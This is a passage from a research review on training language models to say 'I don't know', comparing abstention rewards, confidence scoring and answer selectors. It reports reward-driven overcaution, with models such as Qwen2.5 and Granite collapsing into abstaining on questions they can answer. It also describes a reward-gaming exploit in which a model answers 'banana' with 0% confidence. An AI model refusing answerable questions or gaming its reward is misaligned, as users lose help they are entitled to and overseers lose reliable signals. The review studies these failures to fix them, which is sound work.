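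A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, was more cautious from the start. Given the option to refuse, it answered 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without that option. Its chance of answering still collapsed within ten updates, and the median stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 updates. In its control run, the chance rose to 93% within ten updates and then to 100%.

Between about 6,300 and 7,900 updates, the larger model started answering again. Its median chance of answering returned to 100%, but the mean reached only 65%, so it still avoided many of the questions it knew. The theory allows for this recovery, because the model can slowly learn from the few answers it still gives which questions are worth attempting, but it also implies that recovery can take extremely long. The recovery happened in a single run, and the smaller model did not recover in the time available.

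Automatic grading made the hard questions look harder than they were, but not by enough to change the result. Reviewers checked 3,600 responses and found that the grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording. Correcting for this raised accuracy on the hard questions from about 23% to between 30% and 35%, still far below the 82% threshold.

These experiments show that the collapse can happen, not that it usually does. Che and colleagues built the set of questions so that answering all of them would lose points. They tested only one family of models and did not test refusals in the model's own words. The experiments used ordinary language models, in which the same weights produce both answers and refusals, but the proofs don't fully cover such models.

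### Where abstention training has worked

*TruthRL* (2025) reports success with a similar reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. During training, its models abstained more often on one group of questions and less often on another, rather than moving toward abstaining on everything.

Che and colleagues see no conflict with their result. With λ at 1, the threshold is only 50%, so answering everything may well have gained points on that training data. Some of the tests also gave the model retrieved documents, which can make more questions answerable. *TruthRL* does use GRPO, but this makes no difference because the effective penalty is still 1.

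A penalty of 1 may still be too high for some sets of questions. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that uses the same scoring. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero, although they could abstain. Training those models on such questions could push them toward always abstaining, assuming they abstain whenever their confidence is below some fixed level. Newer models may score better, and developers can choose easier training questions.

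### Changing the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models on medical questions with four possible answers and "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned r, which they varied. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so answering beats abstaining when p is above (1 + r) / 2.

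| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: wrong | Granite 2B: "I don't know" | Qwen 4B: right | Qwen 4B: wrong | Qwen 4B: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

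At a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, neither model could gain by abstaining, since even a random guess is right 25% of the time. At 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether, while Qwen made 29 fewer errors and gave about 13 fewer right answers per 100 questions than at −0.5. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a medical error does more harm than a right answer does good.

Che and colleagues' first condition fits this difference well. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of questions right and Qwen got 67.5%. Granite's accuracy was below the threshold at rewards of 0 and 0.3, the two settings where it mostly or completely stopped answering. Qwen, which never stopped answering, was above the threshold at every setting. But the experiment was not designed to test the theory, and with only about 100 test questions, Qwen's 67.5% can't be clearly distinguished from the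 65% threshold.

Abstaining may also have been close to the best Granite could do. If the version trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining were scored with a reward of 0.3, it would earn about 32 points per 100 questions, compared with 30 for a model that always abstained. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended math questions. It said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them before training, so there was almost never an abstention to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained, although its share of right answers rose from 46% to 66%.

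Jha and colleagues then showed the model examples of abstaining before reinforcement learning began. When they replaced a random 30% of the answers in those examples with "I don't know" and set the reward at −0.5, the trained model abstained on 39% of the math problems. Its wrong answers fell to 26%, about half the original share, but its right answers also fell, to 35%.

Jha and colleagues expected better results from using "I don't know" only for questions that the model had got wrong. Instead, right answers fell to 21% and wrong ones only to 34%. They think the examples contained too many abstentions, since the model was already abstaining about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began. The model was also very sensitive to the reward for abstaining. Raising it from −0.95 to 0 increased abstentions from 5% to 96%.

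A developer could instead vary the reward from one question to the next. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for agents that search for information before answering. Searching takes several steps and refusing takes one, so these agents tend toward what the paper calls "lazy refusal." Its method estimates the chance that the agent will get a question right, and sets the basic reward for refusing at 1 minus an adjusted version of that estimate, so an agent gains little by refusing a question it can probably answer.

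To encourage searching, the adjustment raises p, the model's chance of answering correctly, to a power. With a power of 0.5, for example, a 30% chance would count as 55%, and the reward for abstaining would fall from 0.7 to 0.45. The method also changes the reward during training to counter a collapse. This makes the reward for abstaining respond to what the model can do, but it relies on a good estimate of p.

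### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose removing "I don't know" from training. The model answers every question and reports how likely its answer is to be right. A separate rule, applied only when people use the model, hides answers whose reported confidence is below a threshold.

The confidence report needs a proper scoring rule, one that gives the highest average score for reporting the true probability. They use the Brier score, written here so that higher is better:

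1 − (Y − c)²,

where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time. Reporting 70% earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.70 and reporting 0% earns only 0.30. Neither bluffing nor extreme caution pays.

With this scoring, the model can keep learning even when its reported probability, c, is far off. The push on c is twice the gap between the true probability and c, so it is strongest when c is most wrong. If a model reports 0% for a question it gets right 70% of the time, c gets a strong push upward, because the model still has to answer and its correct answers provide evidence that c is too low. In the earlier setup, a model that stopped answering no longer produced that evidence.

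Using the Brier score alone would reward a model for giving answers it knows are wrong. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time, and honestly reports 30% confidence, earns 0.79 on average. It could earn a perfect 1 by answering "banana" every time and reporting 0% confidence. To prevent this, Che and colleagues add a separate reward of 2 points for each right answer. This reward has to be more than 1 point. The honest attempt then earns 1.39 on average, while "banana" still earns 1.

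The method also fails if designers stop scoring differences in confidence below the threshold, which they might do because those answers will be hidden anyway. In simulations, the model's confidence then settled near the threshold instead of at the true probability, because training no longer corrected it below that point.

With full scoring, the simulated model answered 44% of questions in the case where the best policy answered 47%, and it earned 97% of the best possible score. When Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way, its coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its confidence became more accurate. The 7B model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run.

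These runs don't show whether a model can learn to state its confidence accurately in words, because an added component estimated confidence from the model's internal state. The method still has a practical advantage, since the penalty no longer has to be fixed during training. A hospital could show only answers above 90% confidence, and a pub quiz app could use the same model but show those above 50%.

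### Choosing which answers to show

A developer can also leave the original model unchanged and train a separate program, called an answer selector, to decide which of its answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. For a threshold of τ, a right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong answer scored −τ, and abstaining scored 0. These are the scores that Kalai and colleagues proposed, multiplied by 1 − τ, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining in the same cases.

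The original model wrote 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions. The selector, a separately trained version of the same model, learned to predict which answers were right. Terven and colleagues then used another 500 questions to adjust the selector's probabilities so that, for example, answers it rated at 80% would be right about 80% of the time.

They compared the selector with a filter that took less compute, in which the original model judged whether its own answer was true and a similar adjustment corrected its confidence. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and NQ-Open is a different set of factual questions.

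| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: errors among answers | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best-scoring reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model's adjusted confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
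| Answer selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the confidence filter and made fewer errors, so it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the filter showed only two out of 2,000. The selector learned from every answer in its training set, including the kind it would later hide, so it could not stop learning by becoming too cautious, as a model can when it decides for itself whether to answer.

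Reinforcement learning sharply reduced coverage, but the model still answered between 28% and 46% of the TriviaQA questions across the four versions Terven and colleagues tried. Results varied too much between runs to show which version was best. Che and colleagues' theory predicts that this training would push the model toward answering nothing, because 57% of the original model's answers were right, below the average training threshold of 75%. But the runs stopped after 252 updates and changed only a small set of added weights, so they can't show whether coverage had settled or would have kept falling.

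Terven and colleagues describe another difficulty for a model that almost always answers. If the model answers in every response in a group, a higher threshold lowers all of their rewards by the same amount. At a threshold of 65%, a right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one loses 0.65. At 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so the difference is still 1. Since training compares each response with the others in the group, the higher penalty has no effect until the model abstains in at least one of them.

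The selector worked less well on NQ-Open. When it required at least 65% confidence, only 54% of the answers it showed were right, and at 85% only 66% were. Terven and colleagues had adjusted its confidence on TriviaQA and did not readjust it for NQ-Open. The selector still scored better than the original model's adjusted confidence, but hiding every answer would have scored higher.

Grading errors make that comparison with always abstaining less certain. A person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that the automatic grader had marked 40 right answers as wrong. Correcting the grades of the reviewed responses raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it did better or worse than always abstaining. The improvement on TriviaQA remained.

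A selector can also use activity inside the model instead of its finished answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models from five families and found a small set of components that influence whether the model answers. Components that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that favor abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. On average, the models favored answering over abstaining on 27% of the questions with no available answer.

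A small program trained on the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often. It also cut mistaken abstentions by a factor of 2.5, so its gains did not come from abstaining more on all questions. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, unlike the selector's positive score on TriviaQA. Nguyen and colleagues tested mainly whether a question could be answered, for instance when a needed document was missing, which is a different problem from deciding whether the model remembers a fact correctly.
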